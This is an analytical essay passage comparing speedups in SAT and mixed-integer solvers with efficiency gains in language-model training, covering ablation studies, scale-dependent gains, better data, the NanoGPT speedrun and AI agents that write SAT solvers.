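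Some techniques became practical only after hardware and other software improved. In the 1960s, the first commercial branch-and-bound code ran on a computer with only tape storage, so it had to follow each branch to the bottom before it could try another. Later, the strongest linear programming codes were closed systems that other programs couldn't easily call, which made it hard to use them in methods that repeatedly add cuts and solve again. Martin Grötschel and Olaf Holland, who used IBM's code for travelling-salesman problems, complained that it was poorly suited to adding constraints. CPLEX was designed from the start as a library that other programs could call, and Bixby says that nearly all later solvers copied this design. Better linear programming also reduced the computing time needed to use each cut.

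But better tools don't explain the whole delay. The successful demonstrations of 1983 and 1987 used modified versions of the commercial codes of the time, so those codes could have included at least some of the methods ten years earlier than they did.

Whatever caused the delay, the 1998 jump is a poor measure of how fast people were having ideas. The tenfold gain comes to about 6% a year if we spread it evenly over the 38 years from Gomory's 1960 cuts to CPLEX 6.5. A solver can also use up a backlog of ideas only once. Most Gurobi releases up to version 6.0 still doubled its speed, so progress continued after the oldest ideas were in, but no release on record since CPLEX 6.5 has matched the tenfold gain.

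Linear programming may again be the bottleneck for some problems. Bixby estimated in 2012 that about 2% of real mixed-integer models were blocked because their relaxations were too hard to solve. Gurobi 14.0 includes a heuristic for such models, based on a newer method that can solve very large linear programs on graphics processors. Gurobi doesn't report how much of the release's 26% came from this heuristic.

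### Mixed-integer programming

On balance, mixed-integer programming advanced through a few large families of technique, each made up of many methods. Linear programming, cutting planes and presolve account for most of the speedup in every breakdown so far. A few methods in these families stand out, such as dual simplex and Gomory's cuts, but none produced most of the total speedup, and each took years of engineering to work well.

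Until about 2000, a few releases accounted for most of the recorded speedup, and the largest gain came mainly from implementing published theory. In recent years, a typical successful change has made solvers a few per cent faster on average, and much faster on the problems it suits. The evidence for this is stronger for SCIP, whose developers publish the effects of individual features, than for commercial solvers, any release of which could contain a large unannounced improvement.

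### SAT

SAT progress was more concentrated. In the ablation by Katebi and colleagues, removing clause learning cut the number of runs MiniSat solved by nearly half, while removing any one of three later refinements changed it by less than 2%. On some formulas, clause learning also avoids the exponentially many steps that plain backtracking needs, so no fixed series of 20% improvements to plain backtracking could match it as those formulas grow.

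The large improvement came only when Chaff combined clause learning with watched literals and the VSIDS guessing rule. Counting the three as one large innovation makes more sense than giving each a separate share.

After Chaff, the gains were smaller and came from many sources. Chaff solved 47 of the problems from the 2022 competition, and the 2021 winner solved 284. The largest step between successive solvers in the museum's list, from BerkMin to MiniSat, accounted for about a quarter of that increase. This share is based on counts of solved problems, so it isn't comparable with the logarithmic shares for CPLEX. Together, the smaller improvements mattered a great deal, even though none changed the method as much as clause learning had.

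## What do the same methods find in language-model training?

Clause learning changed how quickly a SAT search grows with the size of the formula, so no single speedup factor describes it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed attempt to divide up progress in language-model training, finds a similar dependence on scale. It estimates that training became about 3,360 times more efficient from 2012 to 2023, and that two changes whose value grows with computing power account for 88% of this gain on a logarithmic scale. But at the scale of the paper's experiments, the gain was at most about 29-fold, and the rest comes from extrapolation.

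### Measuring a training method

A language model has millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In pretraining, the first stage of training, it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large collection of text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts. Researchers measure the amount of computation used, called compute, in arithmetic operations.

The counterpart of a solver's speedup is the compute-equivalent gain, the ratio of the compute an old method needs to the compute a new one needs to reach the same loss. Gundlach and colleagues treat the gain as a function of compute, f(C), where the new method needs C / f(C) operations to match the old method using C. If the old method needs 10²⁰ operations and the new one needs 2 × 10¹⁹, the gain at that level is 5. It could be 2 for smaller models and 50 for larger ones.

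Old training methods still run, just as old solvers do, but using them to train models as large as today's largest would be extremely expensive. Researchers have instead worked from published results, or trained small models and extrapolated.

### An estimate from published models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, took the first route. They collected results for more than 400 models on three standard collections of text, and about 231 of the models had enough information to use. They then fitted a formula of this kind:

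L = (A / N^α) × e^(−a(Y − Y₀)) + (B / D^β) × e^(−b(Y − Y₀))

L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and Y the year of publication. The first term shrinks as models grow and the second as the training data grow. Both also shrink with time, as if better methods had enlarged the model and the data set. The model's effective size grows at a rate of a/α a year and the data set's at b/β. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so effective compute grows at the sum of these two rates.

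By this estimate, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Extending this trend over 2014 to 2023 gives a total gain of about 22,000-fold. Ho and colleagues call this a naive extrapolation, because no comparison in their data shows a gain that large. The compute developers used grew about a millionfold over the same years, so more of the improvement came from compute than from algorithms.

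The formula can't say much about individual techniques. Ho and colleagues did estimate the effect of one, the Transformer, a network design from 2017 that compares each token directly with earlier ones. They put its gain at 7.2, with a range of 3.3 to 45.7, which is about a fifth of the total on a logarithmic scale. (Gundlach and colleagues attribute a figure of 60 to them, but Ho and colleagues were quoting a 61-fold gain that Hernandez and Brown had found in translation.)

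Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that developers choose how much data to use after seeing how good their methods are. A company with an excellent method, for example, may be able to beat its rivals with a modest data set and so not collect more. Its model then does better than the amount of data would predict. If this happens often, the fit makes additional data look less useful than it is, and the estimate of β is too small. Since the rate of progress is b/β, this makes progress look faster than it is.

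The estimate can also be too low if the companies with the best methods have the most data. In Whitfill's simulations with a true rate of 45% a year, a correlation of 0.5 between data and method quality lowered the estimate to 16.5%, and a correlation of −0.5 raised it to 93%.

β was about 0.37 in controlled experiments but about 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' fit. Whitfill therefore estimates, as a first pass, that Ho and colleagues overstated the yearly rate of progress about ninefold, though the two values could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to the size of the models in their data. Because the yearly rate is an exponent, applying the ninefold correction to the whole total would reduce 22,000 to its ninth root, about 3. That seems too low, since gains have been larger in retraining experiments, even with tiny models.

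### Taking a Transformer apart

Gundlach and colleagues ran such experiments. They started with a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older alternative, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3. They retuned the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters, for every version. The results are removal factors, like those for CPLEX:

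| Newer choice | Older choice | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalising the signal before each block of the network | Normalising it afterwards | 1.87 |
| AdamW, a rule for adjusting the parameters | Plain gradient descent (SGD) | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of word order | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm, a simpler normalisation | Layer normalisation | 1.09 |
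| Newer learning-rate schedules | Older schedules | Under 1.05 |

No single change doubled efficiency. To measure the changes together, the team built a "Retro" Transformer with the older normalisation, word-order encoding, activation function and schedule. The modern Transformer was only 1.33 times more efficient than the Retro version, although multiplying the separate factors predicts 3.55. It was 7.9 times more efficient than an LSTM, the leading earlier design, which reads text one token at a time and carries a running memory forward. Multiplying the separate factors for that comparison predicts 21.7.

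By this measure, the techniques reinforce one another, whereas CPLEX's families of cuts mostly substituted for one another. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that modern techniques suit each other, as the parts of a car do. A Model T engine might perform worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, so testing it in the modern car would exaggerate how much engines have improved.

But the size of this effect depends on how it is measured. The factors for single components come from individual training runs, while 1.33 and 7.9 come from curves fitted over many model sizes. Individual runs give joint gains of 2.7 and 5.9 instead, and 2.7 is much closer to the predicted 3.55 than 1.33 is. Using individual runs throughout also lowers the predicted gain for the whole step from LSTM to modern Transformer to about 7.8, compared with the measured 5.9. So the parts probably reinforce one another, but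 perhaps only slightly.

### Why a gain can grow with compute

The ablations fall far short of a factor of 22,000. Even if we add estimates from other papers for better data, better tokens and mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token, the total at this scale is about 76. Gundlach and colleagues therefore tested whether some gains grow with compute. They trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes and fitted a curve to the best loss that each design reached at each level of compute:

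| Design | Fitted loss with C operations |
|---|---|
| LSTM | 1.9 + 39.7 × C^(−0.067) |
| Retro Transformer | 1.9 + 74.9 × C^(−0.089) |
| Modern Transformer | 1.9 + 86.2 × C^(−0.093) |

The 1.9 is the loss that no model can remove, because text is not perfectly predictable. The exponents determine how fast the rest of the loss falls. The two Transformers have nearly the same exponent, so their relative efficiency changes little with scale. The LSTM's exponent is clearly smaller.

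To see what that does, take a Retro Transformer trained with C operations and let K be the number an LSTM needs for the same loss. Then

39.7 × K^(−0.067) = 74.9 × C^(−0.089)

Solving for K and dividing by C gives the gain:

K / C = (39.7 / 74.9)^(1/0.067) × C^(0.089/0.067 − 1) ≈ 0.000077 × C^0.328

Every tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies the gain by 10^0.328, or about 2.1:

| Operations used by the Transformer | Gain over the LSTM |
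|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 14 |
| 10¹⁷ | 29 |
| 10¹⁹ | 133 |
| 1.3 × 10²² | About 1,400 |

The last row shows the result at the compute level that Gundlach and colleagues use for 2023. They report 1,309, and rounding the exponents to three decimals is enough to explain the difference.

They split the 1,309 into two parts. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most additional compute on larger models. In 2022 a DeepMind team found that parameters and data should grow equally, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling after the team's model. The mistake in the earlier rule cost almost nothing at about 10¹⁹ operations, but at 1.3 × 10²² it made training 3.7 times less efficient. If developers followed the earlier rule until 2022, the move from LSTMs to Transformers gained them a factor of 352 and the rebalancing another 3.7. The full breakdown is:

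| Change | Factor at 1.3 × 10²² operations | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, scaled by the 2020 rule | 352 | 72% |
| Rebalancing data and model size | 3.7 | 16% |
| Later improvements, including 2 for mixture of experts | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

An efficiency gain that grows with compute can look like a steady series of new inventions. The compute used for notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year. With the exponent of 0.328, that growth alone raises the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM by about 60% a year. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers, whose efficiency improves by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at twice that of ordinary Transformers.

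Comparing each year's methods with the previous year's removes much of this effect. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains a model in 2026 with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and its 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ for the same result, which is about a 3.3-fold gain. At the 10²⁵ operations the company used in 2025, the new methods might show a 2.5-fold gain. The difference is small because compute only tripled between the two years.

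### How far to trust the 3,360

The largest Transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, and the largest LSTM had 20.5 million. At 40 training tokens per parameter, the largest run took roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ operations. Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10²² operations multiplies compute by about 65,000, so a small error in the exponents would change the result a lot.

Gundlach and colleagues tested this by making the gap between the LSTM's and the modern Transformer's exponents 25% smaller or larger. When they left the rest of each formula unchanged, the total ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. That range is too wide, because changing the exponent alone also shifts the predicted losses for small models, which the experiments measured. When they instead kept each curve fixed at its measured value for 10¹⁶ operations, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. This range is a better guide to the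 uncertainty, and it includes the 22,000 from published models.

The statistical error in the exponents is much smaller than 25% of the gap. A more serious worry is that more extensive tuning might find an LSTM that scales better. Researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers but have published very little on scaling LSTMs. The team tried LSTMs with one and two layers, found that one layer worked better at every size, and tuned the learning rate for each design. The ablation of clause learning had a similar weakness, since nobody had designed that solver to work without it.

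Other studies disagree on whether a network's design can change the exponent. Gundlach and colleagues cite two that found little difference between designs, and one on speech that found steeper curves for Transformers than for LSTMs.

The conclusion that progress was concentrated is more robust than the estimate of the total gain. An earlier version of the paper put the total at 6,930, about twice the current figure, but the share from the two scale-dependent changes barely moved, from 89% to 88%. These changes also accounted for most of the gain in every sensitivity test.

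The 22,000-fold estimate is about 6.5 times the current total of 3,360, but it covers 2014 to 2023, while the total starts in 2012. Over eleven years, Ho and colleagues' rate of about 2.8 times a year would compound to roughly 93,000, or about 28 times the total. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the difference could come from errors in the exponents, better data and tokens, or many small improvements that they didn't test.

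### Better data

Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data, partly because loss depends on the text used to measure it. They estimate from other studies that better data contributed a factor of at most about 3.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, found a much larger effect. They chose a public training recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models with combinations of the two, using between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ operations. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The text collections ranged from OpenWebText, which has about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended, to UltraFineWeb, for which a trained classifier picks pages likely to improve a model. They compared the models by their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions, rather than by loss.

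At 10¹⁹ operations, the newer data gave a compute gain of 12.0 and the newer recipes a gain of 3.7. Patel and Han conclude that the two are mostly independent, because adding a fixed effect for the recipe to a fixed effect for the data explains 88% of the variation in scores. However, effects that add independently to a benchmark score don't necessarily multiply as savings in compute. Here the product of the two gains is 44, but the measured joint improvement, a factor of 1.57 a year, comes to only about 15 over six years.

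The choice of benchmarks also matters. Models trained on The Pile, a collection that includes scientific papers, legal opinions and computer code, did worse than models trained on the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han attribute this to the benchmarks, which consist of English questions close to ordinary web text. Careful filtering may also help small models most, because they have little capacity to spare for less useful text, while large models may learn more from a bigger, less selective collection. The study's estimates also reflect little of the benefit of newer recipes in making very large training runs possible, which Patel and Han consider the recipes' main contribution.

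In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach (2026) doubts that the text itself improved so much. GPT-2's developers probably trained on the same text many times, while later replications used a larger collection once. The developers could have trained GPT-2 much more efficiently by collecting more text and using it better, without improving its quality. Gundlach guesses that quality alone gave a factor of 2 to 4, but thinks data may well account for most of the progress on specialised benchmarks, such as those for advanced mathematics.

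The two experiments don't contradict each other. Patel and Han's oldest recipe already uses a Transformer, so their comparison leaves out the switch to Transformers, which accounts for 72% of Gundlach and colleagues' total. Patel and Han's compute budgets are also too small for the 2022 rebalancing to matter. Epoch AI's *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* takes seriously both the possibility that better data account for most of the measured progress and the possibility that a few scale-dependent changes account for much of it.

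### Reasoning models and progress inside companies

All these estimates cover only pretraining. Since 2024, developers have also trained reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. They train these models with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results on tasks. According to Gundlach and colleagues, Ho and Berg estimated in 2025 that the change to reasoning models was worth about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. Reasoning models cost more to run, so part of the gain comes from shifting compute from training to use.

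Pretraining loss reflects almost none of the progress that comes from reinforcement learning. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a capability index and o3 scored 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures and attributes it to reasoning models. A breakdown of pretraining alone therefore leaves out a change that may be among the largest of recent years.

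Companies know more about their own progress than outsiders do, but rarely publish their measurements. In November 2026 OpenAI released the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5. Kaplan (2026) responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* with the same kind of curve for Anthropic, where he is now chief science officer. Loss fell over time at both companies. Kaplan, who led the work behind the 2020 scaling rule, values loss as a research tool because it can help forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

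*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examined 13 OpenAI models tested on the same sample of the company's own code. The logarithm of perplexity, a standard form of the loss, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times as fast. The change stands out like the 1998 jump on a chart of CPLEX releases, but a curve of loss over time doesn't show whether more compute, better data or better methods caused it.

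### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public record of language-model training that comes close to the solver tests. Contributors compete to train a small model to a fixed loss of 3.28 as fast as possible on eight NVIDIA H100 processors. The text is fixed too, and the model is allowed about 124 million parameters for each token. Each record-setting run comes with its code, so anyone can see what changed.

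The first run, in May 2024, took 45 minutes. By March 2026, 36 people had set 77 records and cut the time to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup that averages about 4.6% per record. The gains varied widely. For example, a new software library for one part of the Transformer made an early version about 30% faster.

Brunborg (2026), in *N-gram hinted language modeling*, reports cutting the record from 39.9 seconds to 6.7 with a single entry in October 2026. The method gives the model hints retrieved from a store of n-grams, which are short sequences of consecutive tokens. Brunborg also lists earlier records, including 29 successive improvements that took the time from 214.2 seconds to 132.2. The median improvement saved 1.2% and the largest 7.6%. Some came from ideas about the network and others from faster code or a newer version of the underlying software.

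| Period or entry | Speedup | Share of the total since May 2024, on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| First 77 records, to March 2026 | 31 | 57% |
| Later records, down to 39.9 seconds | 2.2 | 13% |
| Brunborg's n-gram hints | 6.0 | 30% |
| Total | About 400 | 100% |

For two years, the speedrun looked like a clear case of progress through many small gains. Then a single entry, Brunborg's, contributed a larger share of the speedrun's total speedup than CPLEX 6.5 did of CPLEX's. A count made in September 2026 would have missed this entry, which centres on one idea, unlike CPLEX 6.5.

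Before that entry, Gundlach used the speedrun to estimate that training at this scale became about 1.6 times more efficient each year from 2019 to 2026. Nearly all of the time saved came from doing fewer operations, and doing them faster contributed only about 10%. If Brunborg's run also cut operations in proportion to time, the estimate would rise to about 2.4 times a year.

The figure of 1.6 is close, partly by luck, to the 1.58 a year that Gundlach derives from the ablation and scaling experiments for models of about 10¹⁸ operations. The 1.58 covers 2012 to 2023 and includes the move to Transformers, while the speedrun began with a Transformer. For 2019 to 2023, which both estimates cover, the total gain is 2.85-fold based on the experiments and 6.77-fold based on the speedrun. Gundlach suspects that some speedrun tricks work only at this scale, that contributors have tuned their methods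 to the benchmark, and that the experiments missed some real improvements.

At least some of the gains carry over to larger models. When contributors applied the accumulated improvements to a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the gains were only slightly smaller than at 124 million. Muon, a rule for adjusting parameters that first appeared in the speedrun, was later used to train the far larger models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. But Keller Jordan, who founded the competition, doesn't expect some of the tricks to work at larger scales. The test at 1.5 billion parameters also came before the n-gram hints, which may help less at that size because a larger model trained on more text probably learns most common short sequences anyway.

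## Does the analogy with AI hold?

People used solvers as evidence about AI well before large language models. Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) gathered data on SAT solvers, mixed-integer programming, chess and Go programs, factoring, physics simulations and some kinds of machine learning. Software gains in these fields were roughly 50% to 100% as large as hardware gains. They tended to come in small steps and follow a fairly smooth curve over the years. MIRI, an institute that studies the risks of advanced AI, published the report. It wanted evidence on how far AI could speed up its own improvement, according to MIRI's *“Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains” Released*.

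Later results support the comparison with hardware. In the later figures for mixed-integer programming, software gave a 50-fold speedup and hardware a 20-fold one, so the software gain was about 1.3 times as large on a logarithmic scale. For SAT, the corrected Time Leap Challenge found the two gains about equal. CPLEX's tenfold jump in 1998 fits the smooth curve less well. The machine-learning data are the most outdated. In a summary, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, describes steeply diminishing gains in accuracy and warns that the summary's points leave out everything since 2013.

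Forecasters still cite the rough match between software and hardware gains. The two may roughly match because many ideas become useful only when machines are fast enough. A sceptic can reply that specialists improve solvers by refining methods for narrow problems, while AI has advanced when someone found a new way to frame the whole problem.

Solvers also lack the feedback that interested MIRI, because a faster SAT solver doesn't write its successor. A better language model can help researchers build the next one. The history of solvers may still show how progress divides among techniques, but it can't show how the pace of progress changes once AI systems do the research.

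### Do gains grow for the same reason?

In both fields, some techniques help more on harder problems, and the algebra is the same. If a technique makes one guess in ten unnecessary, a solver that needed T steps now needs T^0.9, so the speedup is T^0.1. That is about 4-fold when T is a million and about 63-fold when T is a billion billion.

The fitted curves for language models have this form too. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the compute an LSTM needs to match a Transformer grows as C^1.33, where C is the Transformer's compute. Equivalently, if an LSTM needs compute K, a Transformer needs roughly K^0.75, apart from a constant factor. A solver technique that made one guess in four unnecessary would have the same effect.

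The causes of speedups are much better understood for solvers than for AI. Clause learning provably saves exponentially many steps on some formulas, but nobody has a comparable proof for Transformers. Gundlach and colleagues note that theoretical work often attributes scaling exponents mainly to the data, which would leave little room for a network's design to change them.

The two fields also differ in who gets the larger gains. Solver users whose problems are easy don't get them. AI developers choose their scale and have kept increasing it, so an old idea can become more valuable every year without anyone improving it. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates the size of this effect using projections from Gundlach and colleagues. From 2017 to 2025, training became 21,400 times more efficient as compute grew, doubling in efficiency about every 7 months.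 With compute held at 10¹⁸ operations, it would have become only 155 times more efficient, doubling about every 13 months.

Even that may understate the role of scale. Gundlach and colleagues count mixture-of-experts designs as a constant twofold gain, but Forethought cites two studies in which the gain grows with compute. The studies differ widely on its size, with one estimating 7-fold at 10²² operations and the other 20-fold at 10²⁰.

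Some gains shrink with scale instead. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, cited by Forethought, claims that filtering the training text helps at low compute, but that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. The value of some solver techniques also depends on scale. For example, some simplification steps save time in a long search but waste it in a short one.

### Do techniques combine in the same way?

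Solver techniques and AI techniques seem to combine differently. CPLEX's families of cuts can mostly replace one another, while the parts of a modern Transformer seem to depend on one another. Multiplying the gains measured by removing one component at a time would therefore understate the combined gain from the cuts and overstate it for the Transformer.

If techniques replace or depend on one another, the results of separate small research projects don't simply multiply. Ten teams that each find a 10% gain may have found much the same gain ten times, because their techniques replace one another. A team may also discard a valuable idea because it tested the idea in a design that lacked the techniques it depends on.

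The contrast is tentative, though, because the Transformer's parts may reinforce each other only slightly, and some solver techniques, such as clause learning and the VSIDS guessing rule, also reinforce each other.

### What stays fixed?

SAT solvers from 1997 and 2026 can work on the same formula, and their correct answers are equally good, so the ratio of their running times is meaningful. The comparison is a little looser in optimisation, since many users accept a good solution without a proof that it is optimal, but the problem is still the same.

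AI training has no such fixed target, because developers change the training text, the tests and the models' uses along with the method. If most of the progress came from better data, which Epoch AI thinks is possible, "algorithmic progress" is the wrong name for it. Epoch AI also warns that relaxing some assumptions could change some estimates of software progress by nearly a factor of ten.

Pretraining loss is the closest thing to a fixed target, but users care about what a model can do. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers has probably produced the largest recent jump in performance, and no study gives its compute-equivalent gain at different scales. Such a study would be hard to design because this training comes last in a long series of steps, and much of its value probably lies in how well the model then handles unfamiliar tasks. Forethought knows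 of no agreed measure of that ability.

Solver comparisons have a milder version of this problem. Without presolve, branch and bound never finishes Bixby's 51-variable model, so there is no old running time from which to calculate a speedup. Nor can a speedup be calculated for a task that no model trained by an old method could do at any affordable scale. In solver tests, researchers can at least count the unsolved models separately.

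### What does it cost to try an idea?

A full test of a new SAT solver on 400 competition problems takes at most about 560 processor-hours, since each run stops after 5,000 seconds. At 10 to 15 cents an hour, that is less than $100. Developers can also test on problems as hard as those scored in the competition, whereas AI researchers usually first test an idea on models far smaller than the ones that will eventually use it.

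Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated how much computing went into such first tests. Barnett listed 36 pretraining innovations behind two openly available models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and added up the experiments in each original paper. Some examples:

| Innovation | What it does | Operations in the original experiments | Hardware, trillion operations per second |
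|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | Builds tokens from frequent character sequences | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 23 |
| Transformer | Compares each token directly with others | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 85 |
| RMSNorm | Simplifies normalisation | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 149 |
| FlashAttention | Computes the Transformer's comparisons with less memory traffic | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2,540 |
| ZeRO | Spreads a model's training data structures over many chips | Negligible | 50,000 |

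The Transformer's inventors trained all their models on one machine with eight graphics processors. Frontier models in 2025 used about 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations, at least 250,000 times as many as all the experiments in the Transformer paper combined. If a rule had limited researchers to the compute used for GPT-2, or to eight of NVIDIA's H100 chips, about half of the 36 innovations would still have been possible. Barnett concludes that limiting compute alone is unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

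These figures leave out failed experiments, earlier work that an innovation built on, later tests at larger scale, and anything that companies kept secret. On the other hand, researchers with less compute would have used it more carefully. Among innovations that needed more than negligible compute, the number of operations grew about 2.5-fold a year, much faster than chips became cheaper, so costs are rising. If the trend continues, the median will reach 10²⁴ operations in 2028.

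Forethought's analysis implies that past progress would have been much slower without growing compute. This need not conflict with Barnett's findings, because Barnett measured the compute needed to find an idea, while Forethought considers how valuable the idea is at different scales. The Transformer took little compute to find and became far more valuable later. By the fitted curves, its advantage over the LSTM was already about 29-fold at 10¹⁷ operations, so a small experiment would have been enough to notice it.

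Other ideas are easy to miss in small tests. Multi-query attention reduces the memory a Transformer needs while it generates text. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, researchers tested it in 2019 mainly on small models, which had memory to spare, and saw little benefit. It later became important in much larger models. In contrast, layer normalisation already helped the small networks of 2016. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) calls advances like multi-query attention compute-dependent and those like layer normalisation compute-independent.

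A small-scale test can also give the wrong answer. Later studies, cited by Gundlach and colleagues, found that the 2020 rule for dividing compute between model size and data was misleading partly because it was derived from small models.

Forethought describes the supply of ideas as a series of pools, each of which opens when compute passes some level. On this view, more compute makes good ideas both more valuable and easier to spot. If nobody had invented the Transformer by 2026, even a badly built one might beat an LSTM by a factor of 100, and noticing this would take little skill. The argument is plausible for ideas whose advantage keeps growing with compute. It doesn't help a researcher who must choose among a hundred ideas that look equally good in small models and can test only two in large ones.

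### Do ideas wait for hardware?

Algorithmic advances often depend on hardware, both in solvers and in AI. Tape storage held back early branch-and-bound codes, and some AI ideas solve problems that exist only on large machines. ZeRO needed little computation to test but used hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s, because its purpose is to coordinate many chips.

Faster machines also make existing software ideas more valuable, as the corrected Time Leap Challenge showed for SAT. So in both fields, a software gain measured on modern hardware is partly due to the hardware.

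But the new SAT solvers still gave a large benefit on the old machine, and anyone could have had it in 1999 with the right code. The corresponding test for language models is to hold compute at a low level. Most of the 155-fold gain estimated for that case comes from the move to Transformers. Without that change, progress at low compute would look much slower still.

### AI systems that improve solvers

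Language-model agents now write and modify solvers themselves, which tests more directly whether this kind of research divides into small tasks. *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes SATLUTION, a system that rewrites entire SAT solvers. It began with five solvers from the 2024 competition and went through 70 cycles of changes. In each cycle, one language model planned the changes and another edited the code. The new version had to compile, handle 115 simple formulas, and then give correct answers with valid proofs on a larger set before it ran on the 400 problems from 2024. The results on those problems guided the next cycle.

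The three best evolved solvers finished 347, 345 and 344 of the 2025 competition problems, which the agents never saw. That year's winner finished 334 on the same machines, and the runner-up finished 331. The project cost less than $20,000, mostly for running the tests.

The 2025 winner was only partly designed by humans, though Yu and colleagues describe it as human-designed. Its developers used three language models to help them rewrite parts of Kissat (Ding, Luo and colleagues, *A Self-Optimizing Framework for SAT Solvers via Population Evolution and Large Language Model Collaboration*, 2025). The main change in the winning version was to a single function that chooses between guessing rules at restarts. In the official results from Codel and colleagues, the winner solved 327 problems and the Freiburg team's Kissat solved 321. The winner did better on formulas with a solution (173 against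 163) and slightly worse on the rest (154 against 158).

The runner-up is therefore the better human benchmark. SATLUTION led it by 16 problems, or about 5%, which is a respectable year's progress by competition standards. The three evolved solvers come from one family, so their similar scores are not independent confirmations.

Most of the techniques in SATLUTION's solvers were familiar. The fastest progress came in the first five to ten cycles, when the agents made obvious improvements such as combining the strengths of the five original solvers. Later cycles added smaller gains. Many of the changes adjust existing techniques while the solver runs, for example by varying how much effort goes into shortening clauses. The evolved solvers also handle symmetry with BreakID, a tool that one of the five originals already used. Yu and colleagues could not separate the effects of individual changes,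 because the agents had added more than 10,000 lines of closely connected code. AI-written solvers thus make it harder to divide progress by technique, at least when nobody tests each change separately.

People still did much of the work, including building the checking and testing programs and writing the initial rules. In an early trial of 20 cycles without those rules, 7 failed and 8 made the solver significantly worse. People also supplied the direction in the later stages, because the agents were good at concrete programming tasks but lacked the SAT knowledge to come up with higher-level strategies.

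A year later, agents could write whole solvers with much less help. In *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*, Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026) asked an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol to write a separate solver from scratch for each of 189 families of SAT formulas. They held back a fifth of the formulas in each family for the final test. The agent had two hours of working time per solver and no general internet access.

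Compared with the best of four recent competition winners for each family, the specialists won on 121 of the 189 families and improved the average score about fivefold, including the time to check their answers. The score counts an unsolved formula as twice the 600-second limit, so the fivefold figure isn't a pure ratio of running times. A specialist cost $37 on average, but the fivefold figure uses the best of three for each family, so the cost per family was about $110.

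Green and colleagues examined the code and found that the specialists won by recognising the original problem behind the formula and applying known methods to it, not by "developing new algorithms". For example, one family of formulas describes placing rooks on a chessboard. Its specialist recognises the chessboard and shows by counting that there are more rooks than rows, while a general solver may need a long search to discover this.

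Most of these specialists reject formulas from other families. On new problems, they beat the existing tools in only two of five real systems, partly because the existing tools don't spend time on proofs and some can reuse work between related formulas. However, a general solver assembled from more than a hundred early specialists won the 2026 competition's SAT track, which ranks solvers on formulas that have a solution. SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026) reports that satsuma-iter+kissat won overall.

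This could change which techniques are worth having. Developers of a general solver have to maintain everything they add, so a method that helps 1% of users may not be worth adding. But a company could have one written for its own problems for around $100.

There is less evidence for mixed-integer programming. In *Agentic MIP Research* (Xu, Zhou and Pokutta, 2026), agents wrote extensions for SCIP that recognise a pattern across several constraints and use it to tighten the limits on variables. With extensions for six well-known patterns, SCIP solved no additional problems. In at least two cases this was because its existing methods already made the same deductions, another example of techniques replacing one another.

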